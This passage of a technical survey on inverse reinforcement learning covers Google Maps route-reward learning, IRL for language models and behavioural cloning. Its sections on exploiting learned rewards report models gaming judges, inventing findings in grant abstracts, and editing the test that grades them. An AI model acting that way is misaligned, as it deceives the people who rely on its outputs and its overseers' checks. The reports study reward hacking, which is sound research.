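Maximum entropy IRL repeats its backward pass for every destination and every change to the reward. The published timings give a rough estimate of how long training on the whole world would take. On graphs of about 124,000 nodes, each gradient step used eight trips and took 2.7 seconds. The world graph has about 1,600 times as many nodes, so if the time grows in proportion, a step would take 72 minutes. Going through the training trips once requires 13.75 million steps, which would take almost 1,900 years on the same hardware. The true figure would be higher, since values also need more sweeps to spread across a larger graph.

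Memory is also a problem. With eight trips, 200 million nodes and five exits per node, the table of rewards has 8 billion entries. At four bytes each, the entries take up 32 gigabytes. That is enough to fill even the larger version of the V100 graphics processors that Barnes and colleagues used, before the program loads any road features.

### Smaller graphs

The first remedy is to divide the world into regions, each with its own reward model, called an *expert*. Each trip belongs to exactly one region, so the experts can train in parallel, and a trip across Nottingham no longer requires a sweep over the streets of Manila. But a region must be at least as large as a metropolitan area because, as Barnes explains, the program has to consider all reasonable routes between a trip's start and end.

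Barnes and colleagues then compressed the graph within each region. The program stores the exits of every junction in a table with rows of equal length, so one junction with five exits gives every row five slots, most of them empty. *Splitting* replaces such a junction with several connected ones that have fewer exits each, which adds a few rows but shortens all of them. *Merging* removes nodes with only one exit, where the driver has nothing to decide, and adds their features to those of the next node. Splitting loses no information, and neither does merging if the reward is a weighted sum of features, but merging introduces an error if the reward is a neural network.

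Together, the two steps cut the average graph from 124,402 nodes to 84,944 and the row length from 4.9 to 3. Training ran 2.7 times faster, at almost exactly one step per second, with no loss of route accuracy. If all regions were this size, one pass through the training trips would take about 160 days of machine time, which could be split across the regions. The final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years to train.

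Storing only the exits that exist, a more obvious way to save memory, made training 50 times slower in a test on Bekasi, Indonesia, because graphics processors handle irregular tables more slowly than regular ones.

### Better starting values

The backward pass computes $Z_s$, the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths from state $s$ to the destination. The original method starts with 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else. Each sweep extends the nonzero values by one segment, so a state 100 segments away stays at 0 until the hundredth sweep.

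MaxEnt++, the method of Barnes and colleagues, instead starts from the exponentiated reward of the single best path from each node, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds quickly. Because that path is one term of the sum, the new starting value always lies between the old one and the answer. In the three-path example from the taxi section, where every path from A to B costs 2, the answer at A is $3e^{-2}\approx0.41$. The old method starts at 0, and MaxEnt++ starts at $e^{-2}\approx0.14$. MaxEnt++ trained 16 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy.

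The sum in the backward pass can also be infinite, whatever the starting point. Roads allow loops, so there are infinitely many paths, and the sum is finite only if path weights shrink with length faster than the number of paths grows. Suppose every junction has three exits and every segment has a reward of −1. Each extra step then multiplies the total weight of the paths by $3e^{-1}\approx1.10$, and the sum grows without limit. With a reward of −1.2, the factor is 0.90 and the sum converges. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. In practice, they saw training become unstable when rewards came close to zero, and they had to choose starting points, learning rates and stopping rules carefully.

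The researchers also tried two standard numerical solvers in place of the repeated sweeps. One solved the forward pass directly but was faster only on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes. The other was accurate near the destination, but its results were unusable farther away, where the correct values are so small that it sometimes returned negative numbers.

### Receding Horizon Inverse Planning

Barnes and colleagues also developed a new algorithm, *Receding Horizon Inverse Planning* (RHIP). It treats the driver as choosing with some randomness for the next $H$ steps and as following the best path after that. The random part is expensive because the program must update the values of all nodes and spread probability over many routes. For each recorded trip, RHIP does the following:

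1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm to find $v^{(0)}(s)$, the highest total reward from each node $s$ to the destination.
2. Update the values $H$ times with the softened Bellman equation, where $s'$ is the node that action $a$ leads to:

$$v^{(h)}(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\,r(s,a)+v^{(h-1)}(s')}$$

3. Turn the terms of the last update into probabilities for each exit.
4. From every node on the recorded trip, follow these probabilities for $H$ steps and then the best path to the destination.
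5. Do the same again, but with the driver's actual turn as the first step. Raise the reward of segments that appear more often in this second version, and lower the reward of those that appear more often in the first.

An earlier method by MacGlashan and Littman also limited the horizon, but assumed zero reward beyond it. A driver with 90 segments to go would then have no reason to head for the destination, so RHIP plans the rest of the trip with a planner that takes little compute.

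Three older algorithms are special cases of RHIP. With $H=0$, the model always takes the best path, and RHIP becomes maximum margin planning if the margin is counted as part of the reward. With $H=1$, it becomes the action-by-action model, known as Bayesian IRL, and with unlimited $H$, it becomes maximum entropy IRL.

The three-path example shows how the model's choices change as $H$ increases. At A, the driver can take road 3 straight to B or a road that later forks into two paths. With $H=0$, the model picks one of the two roads with certainty. With $H=1$, it compares only the best path beyond each road, and since these are equally good, each road gets a probability of 50 per cent. With $H=2$, the first update has already counted both paths at the fork, so the road that forks gets a probability of two thirds, as in the full maximum entropy model.

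On real roads, $H=10$ gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than the maximum entropy method. Ten segments are about a kilometre, or somewhat more after merging. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, considering all nearby options and approximating the rest. But the accuracy advantage is tiny, and the maximum entropy method's numerical problems could also explain it.

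### What the 16 and 24 per cent measure

The abstract reports a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in "global route quality", measured as the share of test trips in which the recommended route exactly matches the driven one. The baseline is travel time plus penalties. For cars worldwide, the share rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent by the paper's figures. The higher figure, 24.1 per cent, covers two-wheelers in the nine metropolitan areas only, because worldwide two-wheeler data did not exist.

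Exact matching counts a route as a failure if even one segment out of 100 differs. Overlap between the two routes improves less, from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent for cars worldwide.

The comparisons in the nine areas separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward model. The linear reward model has 3,900 parameters worldwide, and the neural network has 144,000. The third type of reward model adds a separate adjustment for every road segment, 360 million in all, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero.

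| Method | Car trips matched exactly | Two-wheeler trips matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| RHIP, linear reward | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| RHIP, segment adjustments | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| RHIP, network and segment adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum entropy, network and segment adjustments | 50.1% | 54.9% |
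| Bayesian IRL, network and segment adjustments | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum margin planning, network and segment adjustments | 46.8% | 52.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the segment adjustments. The choice among the three probabilistic algorithms changed the result by less than one percentage point. RHIP's lead over the runner-up has a *p*-value of 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, so neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05. (Barnes and colleagues call both significant and argue that their test is conservative because all the methods were tested on the same trips.) The main reason to prefer RHIP is therefore its speed.

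### Preferences or map errors

The largest segment adjustments often correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it has a gate, and the old rule sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly use the road, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for it. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although posts block it, and the model learned a large negative adjustment.

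Both corrections improve the recommended route without describing what drivers want. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, argue that a known closure should be represented in the road network rather than in the reward, because a finite penalty leaves an impossible route available. They also warn that a flexible reward can reflect missing information, GPS gaps and congestion as well as real preferences. This is a serious problem for predicting how drivers would respond to a new toll, though it matters little for suggesting a route on today's roads.

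Adjustments for individual segments also can't transfer to roads outside the training data. The test trips were on different dates from the training trips, but on the same road network. Even the parts of the reward that could transfer seem partly local, because the experts were less accurate when Barnes and colleagues tested them outside their own regions.

Tran and colleagues also object that a platform selects the observed routes, so the routes may not reflect the population's preferences. The demonstrations came from people using Google's navigation, and many were presumably following its directions. If so, some of the recorded routes came from the old rule. This would bias the learned reward towards the old rule, but it would also raise the old rule's score in the test, so the measured gain may be an underestimate.

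Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that noisy and poor routes remain in the data despite the filtering, and that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' preferences. Their travel-time predictions were static, and engineering constraints kept them from including walking and cycling. The regional experts share no parameters, so what one learns can't improve another. Privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the trips, so outsiders can't repeat the evaluation.

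### Use in the product

Barnes reports that the 360-million-parameter reward model improved routes in live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. The post gives no figures, such as travel times or how often people left the suggested route, and doesn't say whether Google adopted the model permanently.

No larger deployment has clearly followed. Barnes and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, and Rawat and Rust still cited it as an example of large-scale IRL in August 2026. Google's later accounts of its transport research, including *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025), discuss routing without mentioning IRL.

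*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes one of these later projects, a six-month experiment in ten American cities. Google picked roughly 100 congested segments in each city and penalised them in the routing algorithm on alternate days, so that drivers got alternatives of similar length. Fewer than 2 per cent of trips received a different recommendation. Speeds rose by around 2 per cent on the chosen segments and 0.35 per cent across all the affected roads. A driver's choice of route shows how much that driver minds a delay, but not how much weight a city should give to the delay the driver causes for everyone else, so the researchers had to set that weight themselves.

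## Rewards for language models learned from written demonstrations

Text generation has even simpler dynamics than a road map. A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. The language model is the policy, since it outputs a probability for every possible next token.

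This removes two of the obstacles that held back IRL on robots, the need to learn a model of the world and the risk of breaking things in physical trials. A program can also restart from any point in an expert's text by feeding in the text up to that point, whereas FILTER needed a special simulator to start from the expert's states. Demonstrations are often easy to get, too, because people have already written many good answers.

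Generating samples still takes a lot of computation, because a large network has to run once for every token. Summing over all possible texts, as the taxi model did with routes, is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{450}$ texts of 100 tokens.

### Fine-tuning as behavioural cloning

The usual way to teach a language model from good answers is *supervised fine-tuning*. For an expert's text $x_0,\dots,x_N$, it maximises

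$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}\log\pi(x_i\mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations is behavioural cloning, because it raises the probability of the expert's action in each state the expert visited. During training, every token follows the expert's text, but in use it follows the model's own text, which may contain mistakes no expert made. A model that goes wrong on one token in a thousand has a 39 per cent chance of at least one error in a 500-token answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) mentions the same quadratic worst case as the cliff example.

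Practising on its own text may help a language model less than practice helps a robot, though. A robot that drifts off course can learn to steer back, but a language model can't delete what it has written, so a mistake stays in the text even after the model corrects it.

### IQ-Learn as a penalty added to fine-tuning

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) applied both IQ-Learn, which derives a policy and a reward from one value function, and GAIL to language models. They rearranged IQ-Learn's objective so that fine-tuning appears inside it. The program minimises the average, over the expert's tokens, of

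$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning objective. The expression in brackets is the reward that IQ-Learn assigns to the token, apart from a scaling factor, so the second term penalises large rewards. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves only fine-tuning.

A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the scores doesn't affect the fine-tuning loss, but it does affect the penalty. IQ-Learn treats the scores as $Q$ and their overall level as the soft value $V(s)$.

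Suppose $V(s)=10$, the expert's next token has a probability of one half, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is zero if the value after that token is $10+\log0.5\approx9.3$. If the value is 6 instead, the bracket equals 3.3 and the penalty is about $11\lambda$. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the token's probability or either of the two values, so what the model learns about later text affects the probabilities it gives earlier tokens. The calculation uses only the expert's text, so this version doesn't need to generate samples.

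### Quality, diversity and computing time

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They also fine-tuned a PaLM 2 model on GSM8K, summaries of Reddit posts, and 285 million examples of English-to-German translation.

IQ-Learn improved the T5 models' task scores slightly, most clearly in maths. It increased the diversity of their answers more, meaning the answers had less wording in common. Adding a bonus for randomness to fine-tuning also increased diversity, but performance fell sharply. On the smallest sets of news summaries, fine-tuning overfitted and got worse with further training, while IQ-Learn did not. With PaLM 2, IQ-Learn scored higher on all three tasks when the model sampled answers with little randomness.

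GAIL was much harder to use. On T5 it had to start from an already fine-tuned model, and on PaLM 2 it was difficult to stabilise.

For the largest T5 model, one training update took 1.03 seconds with fine-tuning, 1.36 with IQ-Learn and 1.41 with GAIL. Generating a batch of samples took another 1.82 seconds, so an IQ-Learn update that used the model's own samples took about three times as long as a fine-tuning update. In a test on the smallest T5 model, those samples barely improved accuracy but made the answers considerably more varied.

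The researchers also checked whether the learned rewards tracked quality. For summaries of Reddit posts, the rank correlation between the reward and a standard measure of overlap with human summaries was 0.64. For translation it was 0.43, and for maths only 0.17, probably because only the final number counts towards accuracy. Rewards taken from a fine-tuned model had correlations close to zero. These figures come from the version that trained on some of the model's own samples. They don't show what would happen if a model were trained against the reward.

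### A critic that compares two answers

Much of the later work concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Experts usually publish a solution without all the thinking behind it. This makes fine-tuning difficult, because the probability that the model gives the expert's answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and that sum can't be computed. If a reward applies only to the answer, reinforcement learning can still find useful reasoning by trial and error.

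Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, start from the maximum entropy formula. If a model maximises a reward $r$ but pays a penalty with weight $\beta$ for moving away from its original behaviour $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\,e^{r(a,q)/\beta}$$

for question $q$ and answer $a$. As in the taxi study, fitting the reward means raising it for the expert's answers and lowering it for the model's own.

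Their method, RARO, gets its reward from a *critic*, which receives the expert's answer and the model's answer, reasons in writing about which is the expert's, and then picks one or declares a tie. The same language model writes the answers and acts as the critic. On the maths tasks, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so picking an answer has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 55 per cent. The model earns 1 when the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Without the tie option, a model that matched the expert would receive random rewards, because the critic could only guess.

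Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), the DeepMath collection of maths problems, and poetry. The table shows accuracy for the first two and, for poetry, the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
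| Fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Preference training (expert's answer over the model's) | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward for making the expert's answer likely | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from an automatic check | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO beat every other method that used only demonstrations, but training with an automatic check still worked better where one existed. On Countdown, the RARO-trained model tried combinations, checked them and tried others when they failed, which the fine-tuned model did not do. Each training step took 15 to 32 per cent longer than with an automatic check, and RARO needed more steps because the critic also had to learn.

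The critic remained useful after training, unlike GAIL's discriminator at its optimum. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, and using the critic to choose between them in a knockout tournament raised accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent.

### Judges larger than the model they train

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) used a separate judge, which can be much larger than the model it trains. The judge receives one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the reference set. That probability is the only reward. To keep the judge from getting too far ahead of the model, the program skips most of the judge's updates while its accuracy is above a threshold.

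The researchers first chose three tasks with exact answers that can be checked automatically, and used the check only for evaluation. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, solving a version of Countdown in which the model edits a small program, and working out a molecule's formula from a line of text describing its structure.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Automatic check | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
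|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6 billion parameters) | 94.9% (4 billion) |
| Countdown with code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) |
| Molecular formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% (8 billion) | 81.6% (32 billion) |

With a large enough judge, training on demonstrations alone worked as well as training with the automatic check, or better. Part of the reason may be that the judge gives partial credit. The training method compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing if they are all wrong and the check scores each one 0. The judge can still score a nearly correct answer above a wild guess. But the comparison isn't entirely even, because Bou and colleagues trained their method for longer than the baselines. Fine-tuning also beat everything else on the molecular formulas, perhaps because that task requires less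 explicit reasoning.

They then trained a model to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone, a task with no automatic check. The model had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. Evaluators who had or were working towards a doctorate in a biomedical field read one real and one generated abstract and tried to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 9 points, so they did no better than chance. They chose wrongly 44 per cent of the time for the model before training, and between 21 and 37 per cent for three frontier models from other companies. Five language models acting as evaluators chose wrongly less often, 35 per cent of the time for the trained model and at most 4 per cent for any of the alternatives.

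A proposal can deceive a reader without being good. The trained model learned to support its hypotheses with preliminary findings, which it invented because it had received only a title. A reward for resembling real abstracts encourages this, because real abstracts report findings and the judge cannot check the model's. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

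### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

When experts' reasoning is available, a program can learn to score the steps as well as the result. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic to do this from good and bad examples. The good examples are the experts' reasoning and any of the model's attempts that reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples are the model's other attempts and copies of the experts' reasoning with errors added, such as a changed number. The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one.

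They trained three models on each of three sets of questions, covering school maths, medicine and a range of academic subjects. With the best choice of scoring interval, their method beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. On the maths problems, one 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8 per cent with their method, compared with 70.1 for fine-tuning and 89.0 for a reward based on the correct answer. The correct-answer reward did better in all nine cases.

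The learned reward could also help to select answers and locate errors. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. Critics trained on one set of questions also helped to choose answers to other sets, even when a different model had written those answers. When the researchers planted a single error in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in one critic's score came within one token of the error 66 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent by chance.

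The method relies heavily on comparing final answers with the expert's, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as needing no external check. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy on the maths problems was 56 per cent with this comparison and 31 per cent without it. For problems with a single correct number, the comparison is nearly the same as an automatic check. It would help much less with essays, because two good essays rarely match.

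### Demonstrations, preferences and automatic checks

Developers usually get rewards for language models from two other sources. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests.

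A check that covers everything that matters is usually better than a learned reward, because it works from the first training step and needs no second model. But many checks cover only part of what matters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a check covered only the last part of each answer, so a model that cheated earned the same reward as one that solved the whole problem.

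*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a correctness check with demonstrations. Its reward is the result of the check, 1 or 0, multiplied by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the answer. On a set of faulty Python programs, this reward raised the share of correct repairs from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping the changes about as small as those human programmers make. A model rewarded only for passing the tests tended to rewrite the whole program. Training with the discriminator alone kept the changes small but didn't make the repairs more accurate.

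Their story-writing experiment is closer to preference training, although the comparisons came from a language model rather than people. When they trained on those preferences alone, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories. Combining the preferences with the discriminator kept the mix of tones and styles much closer to that of human writers. It raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, slightly below the rate for preferences alone.

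One clear advantage of preference comparisons is that a reward model can learn from a person's judgement that an answer is better than any expert's. A discriminator rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, so a better answer can lose reward for being different. Demonstrations are more attractive when good examples already exist and collecting comparisons would be slow or expensive.

There is little direct evidence on which of the two works better. The preference training in Cai and colleagues' table uses no human comparisons, because it always counts the expert's answer as better than the model's. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) include the same kind of baseline in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They had GPT-5.1 write 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children, and learned a separate reward for each audience from eight features, including length, topic, and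 another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

A language model then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. Fine-tuning won 79.0 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Adding preference training raised this to 82.0 per cent, and adding the learned reward raised it to 85.8. Maximising the two ratings directly after fine-tuning lowered it to 73.8, so learning how the ratings and other features appear in good answers worked better than pushing the ratings as high as possible. Without fine-tuning first, the learned reward reached only 72.1 per cent. With 500 demonstrations, though, it beat fine-tuning whether or not the model had been fine-tuned first.

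### Exploiting a learned reward

A reward learned from demonstrations is still an imperfect measure of quality, and a model can exploit it. Cai and colleagues saw this when they stopped retraining the critic on the model's older answers. The model cycled through exploits that the critic no longer detected, the reward fluctuated sharply after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie. DeepMath accuracy for the smallest model fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, about the same as with fine-tuning. Even with the older answers included, rewards kept oscillating in the poetry task.

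The tricks can be very simple. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator whole stories, it relied mostly on length, and the length of the model's stories rose and fell during training. Giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. In Fanconi and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward sometimes rose without any lasting gain in accuracy, especially when the critic scored individual tokens. The model that had reached 85.8 per cent on school maths got only 38.4 per cent when every token was scored.

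Retraining the judge along with the model offers some protection. Bou and colleagues compared it with using a fixed judge in a task where the model had to write research abstracts without being told the subject. All the reference abstracts were biomedical. The fixed judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had access to the subject and a real abstract to compare with each attempt. With this judge, the model's reward rose steadily, but by the end of training, 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With the retrained judge, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and they stayed about as varied as before training. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the fixed judge wasn't trained on the demonstrations, but it shows how far a model can exploit a fixed judge.

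Demonstrations can also make a model less likely to exploit a faulty test. Damani and colleagues used a version of Countdown in which the model could edit the test that graded it. Models fine-tuned and then trained on the test result cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from their fine-tuned behaviour. With the discriminator, the rate was 1 per cent, and the share of problems the model solved without cheating rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Cheating became more common around step 30, then dropped, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it as the model's work. One in ten demonstrations also contained cheating, so the method tolerated some bad examples. If most had contained it, the discriminator would presumably have rewarded cheating.

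## The costs compared with copying the expert and with writing the reward

Each method so far lowers one cost but incurs another. The tasks in this table differ too much to rank the rows.

| Case | Demonstrations | Environment steps | Known dynamics needed | Forward problem solved | Reusable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's linear program (2000) | Expert's action in every state | None | Yes | Never | One candidate, picked by rules of thumb |
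| Abbeel and Ng, motorway (2004) | 2 minutes per driving style | None reported | Yes | 30 times per style | Not the aim |
| Ziebart and colleagues, taxis (2008) | About 1,850 trips | None | Yes | Per destination, after each change of weights | Yes, for any destination on the map |
| Finn and colleagues, almonds (2016) | 30 | 75 to 130 attempts | No | Once, alongside the cost | Poor: 34% of almonds poured |
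| Ho and Ermon, GAIL (2016) | 4 trajectories in most harder tasks | 25 million in most harder tasks | No | About once | No |
| Fu and colleagues, AIRL (2017) | 50 | Same as GAIL in its tests | No | About once, then once per new environment | Partly: 41% of the true reward's score on the ant |
| Garg and colleagues, IQ-Learn (2021) | 20 on Atari games | About 300,000 on Atari games | No | Never separately | Only if the dynamics hardly change |
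| Zeng and colleagues, single loop (2022) | 1 | One trajectory per reward update | No | One policy step per reward step | Partly: 59% of the true reward's score on the ant |
| Swamy and colleagues, FILTER (2023) | 25 for walking and running | 1 million in a later test | No, but the simulator must restart anywhere | Approximately, from the expert's states | Guarantee covers the policy only |
| Barnes and colleagues, Google Maps (2023) | 110 million trips | None | Yes | Shortened version for every trip | Yes, on the same roads |
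| Language models (2024–2026) | 500 to 285 million texts | Sampled text, or none | Known automatically | About once, alongside a judge | For choosing answers; risky if frozen |

IRL needed only computation on the road maps, but it still needed a great many environment steps on most of the simulated robots. Behavioural cloning needs no environment steps and doesn't have to solve a forward problem. Writing the reward, with or without a language model's help, needs no demonstrations. IRL is therefore worth using only where neither alternative works well enough.

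### How copying errors add up

The quadratic worst case from the cliff example also applies to cloning. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) explained that it arises because a cloned policy's own actions determine which states it encounters.

Suppose a cloned car makes $T=100$ decisions on a trip and goes wrong with probability $\epsilon=0.001$ at each step. After one error it is somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case it loses a point at every step from then on. An error at step $t$ costs $T-t+1$ points, so the expected loss is about

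$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\epsilon T(T+1)}{2}=0.001\times5050\approx5$$

On a trip twice as long, the loss is about 20 points. A car that recovered at once from every error would lose only $\epsilon T$, or 0.1 points on the short trip and 0.2 on the long one. Both cars would score the same on a test that uses the expert's recorded states, because the mistakes that lose the most points happen in other states.

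Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound as $\epsilon T^2$ and note that some tasks do show quadratic growth. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the learner's *own* states, the loss is at most $u\epsilon T$, where $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can cause when the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always limit the damage to three points, the short trip loses at most 0.3. If one error sends the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) accordingly concludes that querying the expert can't improve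 on cloning in the worst case.

### When cloning avoids the extra factor

Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that cloning often does better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analysed cloning that minimises the *log loss*, which means maximising the summed log probabilities of the expert's actions, as supervised fine-tuning does for language models.

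Suppose there are $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, and each step is worth up to one point. The older argument bounds the error rate at an average step by roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, then multiplies by $T^2$. Foster and colleagues instead control the learner's behaviour over whole trajectories. For an expert who never varies, the chance of departing from the expert *anywhere* on a trip is on the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$, and one trip can lose at most $T$ points:

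$$\text{older bound: }\ \frac{T^2\log|\Pi|}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{newer bound: }\ \frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 100 steps per trip, and ignoring constants, the older bound allows a loss of 138 points, which is more than the 100 points a trip can earn. The newer bound allows a loss of 1.4 points. If the only reward is a single point for arriving, the newer bound doesn't depend on the length of the trip.

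The conditions are demanding. The candidates must include the expert's exact policy. The learner must use one policy for the whole trip, because learning a separate policy for each time step brings back the $T^2$ growth. The expert must also always act the same way in the same state. Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable when every step carries reward, unless the expert could recover from mistakes with little loss of reward. They also prove that when the conditions hold, querying the expert during training brings no improvement without further assumptions about the policies.

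In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the cloned policy's loss, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with the length of the task. Those experts were trained programs, and people are less consistent. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) also suggests that compounding errors can have a limited effect. It tested cloned robot policies that carry out several planned actions before looking at the scene again, which is one way to limit these errors. Three rounds of added corrections, with 40 demonstrations each, changed the best number of actions only modestly. That number depended more on whether the expert's choices were based on the current state alone.

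### Large cloned robot policies

Robot developers now clone demonstrations on a very large scale to train *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One such cloned policy won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition on simulated household tasks. Its developers report in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) that the robot was very likely to get stuck after any failed action, because the training data contained no recoveries. Most often it closed its gripper on empty air and never opened it again. The developers added a rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where it was never closed in the demonstrations, which roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks. Training on 50 tasks together also produced some recoveries that nobody had demonstrated, but too few to help much.

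Similar repairs also help real robots. *CARE* (2026) trained policies on demonstrations of corrections and raised the average success rate of a model called π0 from 30.8 to 50.0 per cent on four long tasks with a two-armed robot. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) left the policy unchanged and added a second model that checks the scene after each group of actions, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the next instruction. Success rose from 45 to 62 per cent with π0.5, a later model in the same series, and from 51 to 70 per cent with another company's model. These are averages over 100 trials per method, so the exact gains are uncertain, but in both studies a large share of the failures were recoverable.

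Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, also let the robot practise. Their model starts from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then attempts a task, people label each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the program uses these predictions to mark every recorded action as better or worse than expected. The policy trains on all the data with this mark as an extra input, and at test time the program sets the mark to "better". The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

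Interaction still has a clear advantage because a learner that acts for itself finds its own mistakes and can become faster or more reliable than its demonstrators, which pure imitation can't do. The advantage was large in Han and colleagues' pick-and-place task, where cloning mostly failed.

But Amin and colleagues got these benefits without inferring a reward from the demonstrations. Someone who can see whether the espresso was made can supply the reward directly. This narrows IRL's role in robotics to tasks where success is hard to label or where developers need to reuse a reward in new conditions.

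### Rewards written by language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to automate the trial and error of reward design. The program gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without the reward function, and asked for 16 rewards written in Python. It trained a policy on each one and scored the policies with a *fitness function*, a separate measure of how well a policy does the task. It then gave GPT-4 the best reward and a summary of how each of the reward's terms had changed during training, and asked for 16 new versions. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds.

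Eureka was tested on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. By the paper's count, its rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. The count seems to include ties, since the detailed results describe Eureka as equal or better on all nine tasks of one benchmark and 15 of 20 on the other. The comparison favoured Eureka because its search selected rewards by the same fitness function that decided the result, though the human experts benefited from training settings that had been tuned for their rewards.

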